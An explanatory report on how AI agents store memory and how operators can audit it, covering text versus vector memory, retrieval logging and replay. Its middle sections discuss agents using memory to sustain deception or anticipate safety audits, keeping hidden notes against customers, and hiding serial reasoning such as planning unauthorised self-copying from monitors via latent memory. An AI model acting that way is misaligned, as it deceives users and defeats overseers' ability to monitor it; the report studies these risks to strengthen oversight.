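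Selecting sentences preserves the link to the source but can lose information. As the target length fell from half the original to a tenth, precision against the sources stayed between 0.43 and 0.49, but the score for correct answers fell from 0.32 to 0.19. With full passages, that score was 0.34.

### Does keeping the original words cost accuracy?

Developers of memory systems have reason to rewrite what they store, since short notes use fewer tokens and removing irrelevant text might make the right memory easier to find. Mem0, for example, extracts important facts from a conversation and updates them as new ones arrive. A-Mem links its notes into a network and revises them.

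Adler and Zehavi (2026) argue in *Storage Is Not Memory* that a system can't recover what it discarded before the question arrived. Their system, True Memory, keeps the original events and puts more work into searching them. On LoCoMo, a test with ten long conversations, it answered 93.0 percent of questions correctly, against 61.4 percent for Mem0 with the same answering model.

These figures come from True Memory's own developers, and even in their test, verbatim storage didn't produce the best result. EverMemOS, which also distils conversations into structured notes, scored 94.5 percent. Other developers report much higher scores for designs that rewrite. Mem0's developers report 91.6 percent for their production version, according to *Beyond Recall* (2026), and *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) reports 83 to 90 percent for another system that extracts facts. The teams use different answering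 models and scoring methods, so their results are not directly comparable.

*Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) provides a better comparison because it changes only the stored text, keeping the search method, answering model and scoring the same within each benchmark.

| What the system stored | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversation, in short pieces | 43.9% | 67.4% |
| Notes extracted by a model | 28.0% | 45.4% |
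| Both | 42.5% | 64.6% |

The LoCoMo scores are lower than those above partly because An used only three of the harder question types. The result was unfavorable to An's own note-taking system. When An rebuilt the basic methods of Mem0 and A-Mem in the same set-up, they scored about 22 points lower than the original text did.

In one of An's examples, a summary turns the coding instruction "Please use type hints everywhere" into "the user prefers type hints". A programmer who relied on this plausible summary wouldn't know that the instruction had no exceptions.

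Some rewriting loses much less. *What Deserves Memory* (2025) reports LoCoMo scores of 77.0 percent with raw episodes and 76.9 percent with rewritten narratives. A narrative of a whole episode probably keeps details that a one-line fact leaves out. But the questions were about facts, so the scores don't show whether the narratives preserved who said what, or how confidently.

Keeping the original text also has disadvantages. In An's tests it cost 65 percent more per question, though about the same per correct answer. The model was also worse at recognising unanswerable questions, correctly declining 6.5 percent of them on LoCoMo, against 15 percent with extracted notes. Old statements can also mislead. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that stores which only added entries did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed.

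Repeated rewriting can also damage what an agent has learned about doing a task. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 correct solutions to 33 puzzles it could already solve at least some of the time, and had it turn them into general lessons. Its average accuracy was 58.5 percent without memory, 55.1 percent after one round of updates and 38.5 percent after ten. In tests on other tasks, raw records of past attempts were competitive with the lessons models distilled from them.

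Keeping the original text doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much. An's combined store is the most attractive option for inspection, since the assistant can use short notes while an engineer checks them against the conversation. Its main disadvantages are cost and the privacy risk of keeping everything a customer said.

### Keeping the source attached to a note

When a system has to shorten its notes, their format can help preserve the record of where they came from. In *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), Kwon stored the same 60 claims in two formats, one with the source, certainty and date in labelled fields and the other with that information in brackets after the claim. A model then compressed the notes under very tight word limits.

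Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the claim's uncertain status in the stored text in 30.3 percent of trials with labelled fields and 14.4 percent with brackets. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 56.1 and 40.8 percent. Making the bracketed text longer didn't help. Labels are an easy improvement, but Haiku still dropped either the qualification or the whole claim in more than two-thirds of trials. In the kettle example, it would be safer to have ordinary software copy "source: flatmate" and "certainty: unconfirmed" from one version to the next than to have a model rewrite them.

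Ordinary software can lose those fields too. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a deployed system whose merging step rebuilt each note's record from a fixed list of fields and silently discarded everything else, including a count of how many earlier lessons supported the note. The developers added an automatic test that checks whether merging preserves this count, and they now carry over unchanged any lesson that the model leaves out of a merged note.

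### What ChatGPT and Claude users can see

OpenAI and Anthropic let people inspect some of what their assistants remember. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's current memory system continually updates a broad summary of the user. It can draw on past chats and, depending on the plan and region, on files and connected email. An older version keeps a list of separate memories, and some users can switch back to it.

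Users can correct ChatGPT's memory summary, but it may omit details that ChatGPT can still use. ChatGPT may also link to sources below a personalised response, such as an earlier chat or file, but OpenAI warns that these "may not show every factor that shaped a response". Selecting "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a piece of information but doesn't delete the original.

Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* describes a background process called "dreaming" that picks out useful information from past chats. In OpenAI's own tests, factual recall rose from 67.9 percent in 2025 to 82.8 percent in 2026. That improvement is useful, but a memory could pass a recall test and still record a guess by the user's flatmate as a fact.

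Claude saves memories as separate topics during a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the settings page lists everything Claude remembers, and users can read, edit or delete each topic. Claude can also search old chats and link to them in its answer, but Anthropic describes no similar link from a saved topic to the words it came from.

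Being able to read these entries is an advantage, because the user often knows better than any engineer whether one is right. The customer could open the kettle note and add that the flatmate was only guessing, but they would have to look at the list and remember a remark from months earlier.

Deleting an old chat for privacy can make a memory harder to check, because it may remove the evidence and leave the assistant's conclusion in place. Claude's older memory was a summary that the system updated daily, and deleted chats dropped out of it. Under the new design, a saved topic remains after the user deletes the chat it came from. ChatGPT's saved memories can also remain after their chats are deleted.

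### Notes that users aren't meant to see

Some tasks require an agent to keep information from the user. In Hangman, for example, the host chooses a secret word and the other player guesses its letters. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chat model may choose a word in its private reasoning, but standard chat software discards that reasoning before the next turn. The model then has only the visible conversation, which doesn't record the word.

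Suppose the player can see "_ a _ e", which fits both "cake" and "game", and guesses the letter K. The host should reveal the letter if the word is "cake" and reject it if the word is "game". A model that sees only the conversation receives the same input in both cases, so it gives each reply with the same probability and can't be reliably right in both. Baldelli and colleagues use this argument to prove that such a model can't guarantee both secrecy and consistency. The proof assumes that either word could be the secret. A model that always derived the same word from the opening message would avoid the problem, but anyone who could run it could discover the word.

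To test real models, the researchers stopped a game partway through and copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word that fitted the clues. A consistent model would confirm only the word it had revealed. Standard chat models failed regardless of size, and so did systems that retrieved earlier memories. Models were consistent when the software gave them a private notebook, updated it at each turn and put it back in the prompt.

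Players can't see the notebook, but it is ordinary text and an operator can read it. If a model read its memory directly as vectors, even the operator couldn't read it. A tutor may have good reasons to hide an answer from a student, but the same design would let a shop's agent privately record that a customer will probably accept a smaller refund. The customer could not discover or correct the note.

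An agent's reasoning text can also serve as private memory if the software keeps it in later prompts. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested whether agents need this retained text. Their agents had to move unlocked files to an archive without touching locked ones. The agents occasionally received a message that a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked, so they had to work that out from earlier events.

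Qwen3 8B broke the rule in 22.8 percent of its attempts to move or delete a file when it wrote no reasoning, and in 1.4 to 2.3 percent when it wrote reasoning at each step, depending on how much earlier text stayed in the prompt. Keeping the old reasoning lowered the rate by only 0.5 percentage points in episodes of eight turns and by 2.8 points in episodes of sixteen. The eight-turn difference could be due to chance.

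Old notes could also do harm. In 75 cases, a note correctly described a file as unlocked, and then a new event locked the file. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3 8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when its notes were still there and in 10 when the software had removed them. With the notes still there, fresh reasoning reduced the number of cases to 21.

These results suggest that an overseer should concentrate on the reasoning an agent writes just before it acts. The full list of events stayed in the prompt throughout, so the results don't show that agents can do without memory. An agent that sees only a summary of those events might depend much more on its notes. The experiments also used only two small models and a simple task.

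### DeChant's rules for an agent's memory

In a paper at the 2025 Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, DeChant proposed rules for episodic memory, an agent's record of events it took part in. DeChant worried that these records would help agents maintain a deception or learn when to expect a safety audit. Agents might also combine memories in unforeseen ways. For example, a household robot might see its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour and later enter the neighbour's flat to do the same, without understanding that the owner had asked permission.

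DeChant's proposals come down to four requirements:

- People can interpret the memories accurately, either directly or through a reliable summary.
- Users can add and delete memories.
- Agents can't change memories after creating them.
- The memories are separate from the model's weights, so that someone can remove them cleanly.

Saved text easily meets the last requirement, but readable text can still fail the first. The sentence about the kettle is easy to understand but misreports what the customer said. DeChant expects full recordings to often be too large to use and suggests training systems to write summaries focused on safety. Mody's results are a reason to check such summaries against the recordings, since a summary can support a claim even when its link to the source is missing.

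DeChant's ban on editing would rule out the merging that Mem0 and A-Mem do, as well as a summary that an assistant continually rewrites. The studies of repeated rewriting support the ban. But if Alice stops being an administrator, an agent that can't revise the entry saying she is one needs another way to learn of the change. A dated correction that refers to the earlier entry could work, provided that later searches return both.

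DeChant also hopes that people will use these memories to monitor agents, which conflicts with giving users complete control over the memories. If the shop could delete any episode from its agent's memory, it could remove the record of a refund the agent had wrongly refused.

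## Memory stored as vectors that the model reads directly

The merged note about the customer's kettle is wrong, but the customer can read and correct it. They cannot do this with latent memory, which the model reads as vectors. A guess or a plan could pass from one session to the next without appearing in words.

### An exact cache of known text

The key-value cache, a widely used store of vectors, mostly avoids this problem. As a transformer reads a prompt, its attention layers compute two vectors for each token, a key and a value. The key affects how much weight later tokens give to that token, and the value holds the information that attention passes on. Companies that run models commonly save these vectors in the cache so that a model doesn't have to process the shop's whole returns policy again for each customer.

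Nobody can read the numbers in the cache, but the policy and the model's weights determine all of them, so an engineer who has both can rebuild the cache exactly, apart from rounding. The cache saves computation but adds no information beyond what is in the policy.

This holds only if someone has kept the complete text behind the cache. After the first layer, a token's keys and values also depend on the tokens before it. Suppose a customer's complaint comes before the returns policy in a prompt, and the software saves only the part of the cache that covers the policy. The saved vectors may carry information from the complaint, even though the policy doesn't mention it. If software shortens a cache by merging or dropping entries, an engineer can still read the full text but can't tell how much of it the model will receive.

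### Memories with no matching text

A system could also save activations from its own sessions and feed them back to the model later. Even if the text of those sessions still exists, the activations may contain information that no sentence in it states.

Other systems compress documents. Memorilla, for example, turns a set of stored embeddings into 16 vectors. In *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025) describe a related approach in which software encodes documents in advance and the model reads the results through extra attention connections. They say this contact between model and document is shallow and often lowers performance, especially when there are only a few documents.

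Parametric RAG turns documents into changes to the model's weights.

| What the system stores | What an operator can still read | Use today |
|---|---|---|
| Exact key-value cache of a saved text | The whole text | Commercial |
| Activations from the model's own sessions | The conversations, if someone kept them | Research |
| Documents compressed into a few vectors | The original documents | Research |
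| Documents turned into weight changes | The original documents | Research |

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues likewise distinguish memory features already in wide use from weight changes after deployment, which researchers are still studying. The memories that ChatGPT and Claude show their users are text.

### Turning documents into weight changes

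P-RAG, the first system of this kind that Tang and colleagues examine, makes a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each document. The software asks the language model to write several paraphrases of the document and a set of questions with answers, then trains the adapter on them. When a customer asks a question, the retriever selects documents as usual, and the software adds their adapters together:

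Δθ = Δθ₁ + Δθ₂ + … + Δθₖ

Here Δθ₁ is the adapter for the first document and k is the number of documents. The model answers with weights θ + Δθ, where θ is its original weights. Its prompt contains only the question.

If the shop used P-RAG and the search found passage B, the hygiene exception would not appear in the prompt. The log could still list B among the selected documents, and the engineer could test B's influence by leaving out its adapter and asking again, just as they could delete a passage from a prompt. But no one could read the adapter to check whether it had kept the words "once unsealed". A mistake in one of the paraphrases could also enter the weights, much as a mistaken summary can enter a text memory.

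Later designs save work but make some of these checks harder. DyP-RAG uses a trained network to produce an adapter from the model's internal representation of a document. PolyP-RAG encodes a collection of documents into a few shared adapters, so an individual document has no adapter of its own to remove.

P-RAG's advantage in accuracy is smaller than it first appeared. Earlier studies used F1, which here measures word overlap with a reference answer and penalises extra words. In one example, ordinary RAG's correct but detailed answer scored 0.33, while P-RAG's short answer scored 1.0. When Tang and colleagues checked only whether a response contained the right answer, P-RAG did not consistently beat ordinary RAG. It was less affected by irrelevant passages but much weaker on questions that required facts from several passages.

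Combining the adapters with the text worked best and also made models more likely to follow passages that contradicted what they had learned in training. However, this combination could mislead an auditor, because the prompt would look like that of an ordinary RAG system while the same documents also affected the answer through the weights. An auditor who deleted a passage from the prompt but left its adapter active would underestimate how much the document mattered. Tang and colleagues rate interpretability as high for ordinary RAG and low for both other designs, although these ratings are judgements and not measurements.

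### How memory affects opaque serial depth

An unreadable memory can hide facts and, if a model keeps rewriting it, can also carry the results of earlier reasoning into later sessions. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) offers a way to reason about this.

A neural network can be treated as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on its longest path. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps. By this method, a small network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of four units has a depth of at most 9. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, has a depth of at most 11,662 for each token it writes.

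These figures are upper bounds because the measure is defined by the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, and that circuit is very hard to find. The measure counts only steps that depend on earlier ones, as the steps of a long plan often do. The number of operations that run in parallel doesn't affect it.

Opaque serial depth is the longest path that doesn't pass through a readable step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat each token that a standard transformer writes as readable, so the count starts again at every token. The depth then grows roughly in proportion to

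L × (log T + log D)

where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the width, meaning how many numbers the model keeps for each token.

Readable memory doesn't change this figure. If the shop's agent writes a note on Monday and reads it on Friday, the path from Monday's computation ends at the note, and Friday's session starts a new path. This holds however many sessions the agent runs.

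Unreadable memory lets a path of opaque computation continue from one session to the next. A model can write vectors on Monday, then read them on Friday, process them further and write new ones for later sessions to build on. Layers, width and tokens alone therefore don't limit the path's depth. Counting how many times the model runs or writes to memory would give a limit, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect it to be too high to provide any assurance.

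The argument holds only if the system reads from memory, processes what it reads further and writes the result back. Memorilla, for example, doesn't write the results of its reasoning back into its index, so its longest opaque path ends after the embedding model, the trained module and the language model. This adds a fixed amount of depth, however many questions people ask. Even when the depth is low, an operator may not be able to read the memory.

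### What counts as a readable step

Any calculation of opaque depth depends on which steps count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that deciding this requires judgement, and they suggest two tests. One is whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning by looking only at the step in question. The other is whether training has pushed the step towards ordinary human language, without strong pressure to use it for something else.

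Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the second test into a more specific rule. They work mainly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and call their measure NLS depth. A step counts as readable if it meets these conditions:

- The model's initial training taught it to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
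- Developers have not since added other kinds of output, such as raw vectors or invented symbols.
- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the output as a different kind of data.
- Training has not adjusted the model by sending gradients back through that step from later parts of the computation.

The rule deliberately counts a model's text as readable even if later ordinary training makes it garbled. An agent could therefore fill its text memory with private shorthand without raising its NLS depth. Sheffield and colleagues accept this weakness because they want a measure that a company can calculate before it trains a model. For a memory system already in use, asking people to answer questions from the stored notes would be a better check.

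Sheffield and colleagues treat an agent that stores memories as a single system, so an opaque path can span sessions. Memories, summaries of a long session and messages between agents leave NLS depth unchanged if they are written as text. NLS depth increases when a model stores activations in an opaque memory bank and reads them later, and the longest chain of such memories determines the total.

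### A hundred linked sessions

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give this approximation for a single pass through the model:

NLS depth ≈ L(4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is again the number of layers, d is the width and S is the number of tokens in the context. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number. The logarithms appear because most of the depth comes from adding long lists of numbers.

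Suppose the shop's agent uses a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens. These last two numbers are 2¹³ and 2¹⁷, so the depth is

60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 5,160

Doubling the context would add only 60 to the depth. Linking a hundred sessions with text notes would add nothing, because the longest opaque path would still fit inside one pass. If latent memory linked the sessions instead, the depth could reach about 516,000 (100 × 5,160). By comparison, Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with written reasoning whose depth exceeded 17,000.

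The agent would approach 516,000 only if each session passed results from the end of the network to the start of the next session's computation. If the agent saved activations from layer 30 instead, each session would add about half as much. If the memories came only from documents and the model never updated them, the hundred sessions would not form a chain.

Most importantly, depth measures how much hidden serial computation could take place, not how much did. An agent might use all hundred links just to carry forward a customer's delivery address. Sheffield and colleagues care about the capacity because they expect some harmful tasks, such as planning to run a copy of a model without permission, to require a lot of serial reasoning. A model with little opaque depth would have to write some of that reasoning down, where a monitor could read it, while a model with a deep chain of latent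 memories might be able to do it all without writing any down.

The rule treats weight changes differently from saved activations. Repeated training updates during a single session count towards NLS depth, but training between sessions usually doesn't, even when the model is already in use. Sheffield and colleagues regard training between sessions as a separate process that the company runs on its model.

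That seems reasonable for occasional retraining, but it is harder to defend for memory. Suppose one agent saves its activations each night, while another is trained each night on that day's experience. An auditor could read neither memory, yet only the first would raise NLS depth. Not every weight change is exempt, though, because Sheffield and colleagues object to designs that feed activations straight into a process that changes the model. An agent that used a network like DyP-RAG's to turn its own activations into adapters would probably raise NLS depth too.

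### Arguments for memory that isn't text

The survey *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that text is an inefficient way to store what a model has computed, because many words serve grammar and continuity instead of content, and turning vectors into words and back takes computation and can lose detail. Memorilla's results on FactKG support the efficiency claim for one task.

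Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) point out in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* that an agent with a growing collection of notes still starts every session with the same weights. It can use a lesson only when the search finds the right note. They propose training some lessons into the weights so that the agent can use them without finding a note.

Their main result concerns new combinations of familiar ideas. Suppose refunds depend on pairs drawn from 100 conditions, such as "opened" and "bought in a sale". There are 4,950 possible pairs. Assume that an agent with text memory always gets a pair right if its store contains an example of it. For other pairs, it has to generalise from the examples it retrieves, with an accuracy of at most a. To reach an overall accuracy of t, it needs at least

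n ≥ [(t − a) / (1 − a)] × k(k − 1)/2

stored examples, where k is the number of conditions. If a is 60 percent and the target is 95 percent, the agent needs at least 4,332 examples, or nearly nine-tenths of all the pairs. A suitable model that learned from the same examples by changing its weights might need far fewer. The number it needs depends on how complicated the underlying pattern is, so it need not grow with the number of pairs.

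The result depends heavily on a. If the agent can handle unseen pairs with 95 percent accuracy, the formula no longer requires any stored examples. The shop might reach that accuracy by putting the pattern in the prompt as a general rule. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They haven't compared the two approaches on frontier models with equal computing budgets, and they describe the existing experiments as mixed.

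The theorem also gives little support to systems such as Memorilla, because vectors that a model reads alongside its prompt leave its weights unchanged, just as text does. Xu and colleagues recommend keeping personal, temporary and fast-changing information in an external store, where operators can inspect and delete it. They would put only selected lessons into the weights, through a separate process that records each lesson's source, tests the updated model and keeps earlier versions in case something goes wrong.

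Those precautions matter because training on a bad lesson can make it harder to remove. If an attacker plants a false note in a text memory, an operator can find the entry and delete it. If the agent then trains on that note, the false information may be harder to find and may affect more of the model's behaviour. Xu and colleagues don't claim that either kind of memory is safer overall, since systems that save text automatically are also easy to attack.

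Some designers might also argue that a slow memory loop is less dangerous than a fast one. In latent reasoning, a model feeds vectors back into itself at every step and could complete thousands of hidden steps within one answer. A memory that changes once a day gives overseers time to examine the agent between changes. Sheffield and colleagues consider opaque memory somewhat less concerning for this reason, and discuss an alternative definition that would ignore loops as slow as one step per day or week. They still prefer to count slow loops because they worry about a model storing and fetching information that people can't understand.

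Such an exemption would have to depend on elapsed time, since sessions can follow each other quickly. A customer who contacts the shop once a week would take almost two years to create a hundred links, while an automated agent that starts a session every minute would take less than two hours. The extra time also helps only if overseers can examine the memory.

### Attempts to read the vectors

A natural language autoencoder is one possible way to do that. Researchers retrain a copy of a model to describe another model's activations in ordinary text. The training rewards descriptions that let software reconstruct the original activations.

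Sheffield and colleagues argue that storing these descriptions in place of the activations would not make a system's memory readable, so they don't count text from a strongly optimised autoencoder as a readable step. If the descriptions were long enough to allow nearly perfect reconstruction, storing them would amount to storing the activations. Training might also turn the words into a code, so that a sentence about kettles held information about something else.

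The same concern applies less strongly when an engineer uses an autoencoder only to inspect a memory. A fluent description could still be misleading. The engineer could test the autoencoder on sessions whose text still exists, for example by checking whether its description of the kettle conversation shows that it was the flatmate who suspected a fault.

Some latent systems come with a decoder that operators can run when they want to see text. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested one such decoder. They compared a model that wrote out its reasoning with two that replaced it with a few vectors, CODI and SIM-CoT. All three came from the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model. SIM-CoT's developers had trained it together with a decoder that turns each vector into a written reasoning step.

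The researchers trained the models to use hints, then added a hint to each question, such as a user's remark that the answer might be 1020. Monitors had to detect whether the hint had changed the answer. Some monitors read text, including text from the decoder or the logit lens. Others were probes, small classifiers that read the model's activations directly.

On maths problems, a trained monitor that read text from the logit lens did about as well as one that read ordinary written reasoning. The purpose-built decoder didn't improve detection. On common-sense questions, neither kind of text helped much, and the decoder produced the same uninformative pattern, beginning with "People", for every vector.

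Probes on the activations at the answer were usually the most accurate monitors, but they became less reliable on new sets of questions. The table gives their AUROC on the new sets, with the change from the original datasets in brackets.

| How the model reasoned | New maths problems | New common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Written text | 0.91 (no change) | 0.76 (−0.05) |
| CODI vectors | 0.87 (−0.03) | 0.74 (−0.17) |
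| SIM-CoT vectors | 0.85 (−0.05) | 0.53 (−0.25) |

For SIM-CoT on the new common-sense questions, the probe did little better than guessing and worse than the 0.63 scored by a simple rule that flagged every answer matching the hint.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that moving reasoning into vectors doesn't necessarily make a model harder to monitor, and that the task and the level of access matter more. This is encouraging for maths, but answering customers from stored documents is probably more like the common-sense questions, where several lines of reasoning can support the same answer. The models were also small and used their vectors within one answer instead of saving them for later sessions.

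Probes are also limited as a way to read memory because they detect only what their developers trained them to detect. A probe for hints wouldn't reveal that a memory had lost the hygiene exception. To train a probe for that loss, someone would first have to suspect it and collect examples of it.

Researchers also disagree about how much weight to give success in reading vectors. Engels and colleagues sharply lowered their estimate of DiffusionGemma's opaque depth once they could translate its vectors into likely words. Sheffield and colleagues still place DiffusionGemma among the designs that substantially increase NLS depth. They value such research but doubt that it can fully replace written reasoning, and they expect it to become less effective as models grow. For an existing memory system, test results seem more informative than a rule about its design. The rule is meant for companies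 that are still deciding what to build and don't have test results yet.

### Warnings and proposed disclosures

Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit groups for *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute. They identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, and named memory architectures as one of five sources of information that overseers rely on.

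Current systems store memories and exchange messages in text, which helps people oversee them. The report warns that future systems might instead store memories as vectors or keep updating their weights between sessions. In a summary of the report, Taylor advises developers to keep reasoning and memory in text where possible, along with logs detailed enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour.

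UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* is a forecast based on interviews, published research and the institute's own analysis, not a record of harm that vector memory has already caused. The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will replace written reasoning. The institute also warns that some oversight could disappear unnoticed because companies don't routinely track many of the properties it depends on.

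Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) aims to prevent that. It asks AI companies to publish regular reports on the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, including those they use only internally. The reports would cover general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier. Ideally, companies would also disclose whether agents share memories stored as vectors, communicate through vectors or receive parts of each other's key-value caches.

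Outside evaluators would verify the reports. They might not need to see a model's design, because interviews with employees and a way for staff to report false statements might be enough. Companies would also share their evidence on how well people can monitor their models, perhaps every six months, and let outside experts run further tests. Companies would publish a policy explaining which designs they think could hide more reasoning and how they would weigh performance against the loss of oversight.

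Companies already make some statements of this kind. Sheffield and colleagues quote Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Outsiders can't verify this from published information, and the statement doesn't cover whether any latent memory connects one session to the next.

For retrieval and memory, asking how agents store shared memories may be more useful than asking for the depth figure. Redwood Research acknowledges that sharing parts of a cache could allow worrying hidden communication between agents while adding little depth. The proposal also covers only companies with models near the frontier. Memorilla works without changing the language model, so a business could add something similar to a smaller open-weight model, and its customers would have no report to consult.

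## What operators can record, replay and disclose

UK AISI counts investigating incidents as part of overseeing AI systems, alongside testing before release and monitoring during use. When an assistant gives a wrong answer, investigators have to work out the cause from whatever records its operator kept. A log may record that the assistant searched the staff handbook at 10:14, but not its query or the results.

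*Auditable Agents* (2026) calls an action covered if it appears in the log, and recoverable if the log has enough detail to reconstruct it. If a log listed all 20 of an agent's searches but included the results of only five, all 20 would be covered but only five would be recoverable.

### What to save for one answer

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a RAG response depends on the prompt, the retrieved text, the template that combines them and the model's configuration, so the record must include all four. For the retrieved text, that means recording the passages, their source documents, their similarity scores and the access filter, which limits the documents a particular user may search. If the record omits the filter, an engineer could mistake a missing permission for a bad search.

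To explain why a passage didn't reach the model, the operator also needs records from the earlier stages. A full record of one answer would contain:

- the user's question and every rewritten query
- the versions of the embedding model and the index
- the score of each candidate passage, including those just below the cutoff, before and after reranking
- the exact prompt, with its instructions and the order of its passages
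- the text of every memory that the system read or wrote
- the version of the model that answered and its sampling settings, which control how randomly it picks tokens
- the answer, any tool outputs and any written reasoning

The rewritten queries matter most for agents, since the user's question alone isn't enough to reproduce a search that depended on earlier results.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends storing what a tool returned separately from what the model concluded. For example, "The search returned no results" is an observation, while "the company has no leave policy" is the model's interpretation. If the software saves both as generic messages, a later reader may mistake the interpretation for something the search found.

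Operators can test their logs before anything goes wrong. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes listing common audit questions and checking that software can answer each one from the records. A shop, for example, could pick an old answer at random and ask an engineer to find in the logs which version of the returns policy the model had read.

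### A withdrawn leave policy

Suppose the shop also runs an assistant for its staff. Until 31 March, employees could carry ten days of unused leave into the next calendar year. From 1 April, a new policy allows five. On 14 April an employee asks how many days they can carry over, and the assistant answers "ten". The table shows what the records might contain for five possible causes of this answer.

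| Cause | Policies in the index on 14 April | Search results | What the prompt contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale index | Old only | Old policy first | Old policy |
| Ranking error | Old and new | Old policy second, new policy ninth | Old policy |
| Ignored passage | New only | New policy first | New policy |
| Answer from training | New only | New policy ninth | Neither policy, and no mention of ten days |
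| Bad saved memory | New only | New policy first | New policy and a saved note that says ten |

A model can read an old policy because the index is stale or because of a ranking error. The prompt log shows the same old policy in both cases, but an engineer can find the cause by checking a snapshot of the index. If the new policy was missing, the engineer needs to repair the document import. If both policies were there, the engineer needs to fix the ranking or filter out withdrawn documents.

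The retriever's and reranker's scores help to locate the source of a ranking error. If the retriever placed the new policy third and the reranker moved it to ninth, the reranker caused the error. If the new policy was in the index but has no score, either the access filter excluded it or an approximate search skipped it. The engineer can check the filter, then compare the query with every vector in the snapshot to see how the policy would have ranked.

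The memory log identifies the saved note and the conversation it came from. If the assistant wrote the note in February, the note was correct at the time, and the fault is that nothing updated it in April.

A model that ignores a retrieved passage may answer from its training instead. If the prompt contained the new policy and didn't mention ten days, the model failed to use the passage and probably got "ten" from its training. The old policy may have been on the shop's public website, or ten days may be a common allowance. The model could also have made an arithmetic mistake.

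With the saved prompt, the engineer can run controlled tests. If the prompt contained the old policy, they could change "ten" to "eight" and see whether the answer changed too. Such edits need careful checking. *RAG-Stress* (2026) examined 788 questions to get 500 usable pairs of original and edited passages. It rejected some because the true and false answers overlapped, and many more because the shortened passages didn't cleanly separate the two answers. It also tested the same document in first, second and fourth place in the prompt, keeping the other documents in a fixed order. The engineer could similarly move the new policy to the top to see whether its position had mattered.

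Some explanations would remain indistinguishable:

- If the old policy and the saved note both said "ten", removing both might change the answer, but that wouldn't show which one the model had used on 14 April.
- If the model had also learned "ten" in training, changing the number in the old policy wouldn't settle which source it had used, because on 14 April they agreed.
- If the model answered "ten" despite reading the new policy, its outputs wouldn't show whether it had overlooked the passage or overridden it.

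The shop can fix the problem by removing both the old policy and the note, without settling these questions. The questions matter more if the shop and the model's supplier disagree about who was responsible.

### Why a replay can fail

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* defines replay as rerunning or re-evaluating a decision with the same recorded inputs. Asking the same question a month later isn't a replay in this sense. If an update has removed the old policy by 14 May, the assistant may correctly answer "five", and the engineer will find nothing wrong.

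Operators can keep dated snapshots of the index. For a million passages with embeddings of 768 numbers each, the uncompressed vectors take about 3 gigabytes, so daily snapshots for six months would take about 560 gigabytes. Recording each addition and deletion takes much less space and lets operators rebuild the index for a given date. But the rebuilt index may not return exactly the same results, because some approximate indexes depend on random choices and the order in which the software added the vectors.

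*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that re-embedding a collection with a new model silently invalidates every earlier similarity comparison. A score of 0.84 from the old encoder in April and a score of 0.79 from the new one are on different scales. If the old encoder is no longer available, the saved scores may be the only evidence of the original ranking.

After a stored text is deleted, its identifier in the log may no longer point to any text. The operator can save a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, to check whether a backup copy is identical, but can't restore the text from the hash.

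A company that rents a model over the internet can't stop its supplier from changing or retiring it. Even if the same version is still available, the supplier may not guarantee the same answer to the same prompt. Some services accept a seed, a number that controls the random choices, but reusing it only makes the same answer more likely.

A single replay proves little. If a model answers "ten" in 30 percent of runs, there is a 17 percent chance that none of five replays will give that answer. With ten replays, the chance is below 3 percent.

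Saving the output of every stage lets operators test later stages even after the index has changed. *CascadeLedger* (2026) audits how software routes queries between services. It keeps each query, the services' responses and the final answer, so the audit can use the stored responses. Similarly, the shop's engineer could use a saved prompt to test the model, or a saved list of candidates to test the reranker. Neither record would help the engineer investigate a passage that the search had never scored.

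### OpenTelemetry's conventions

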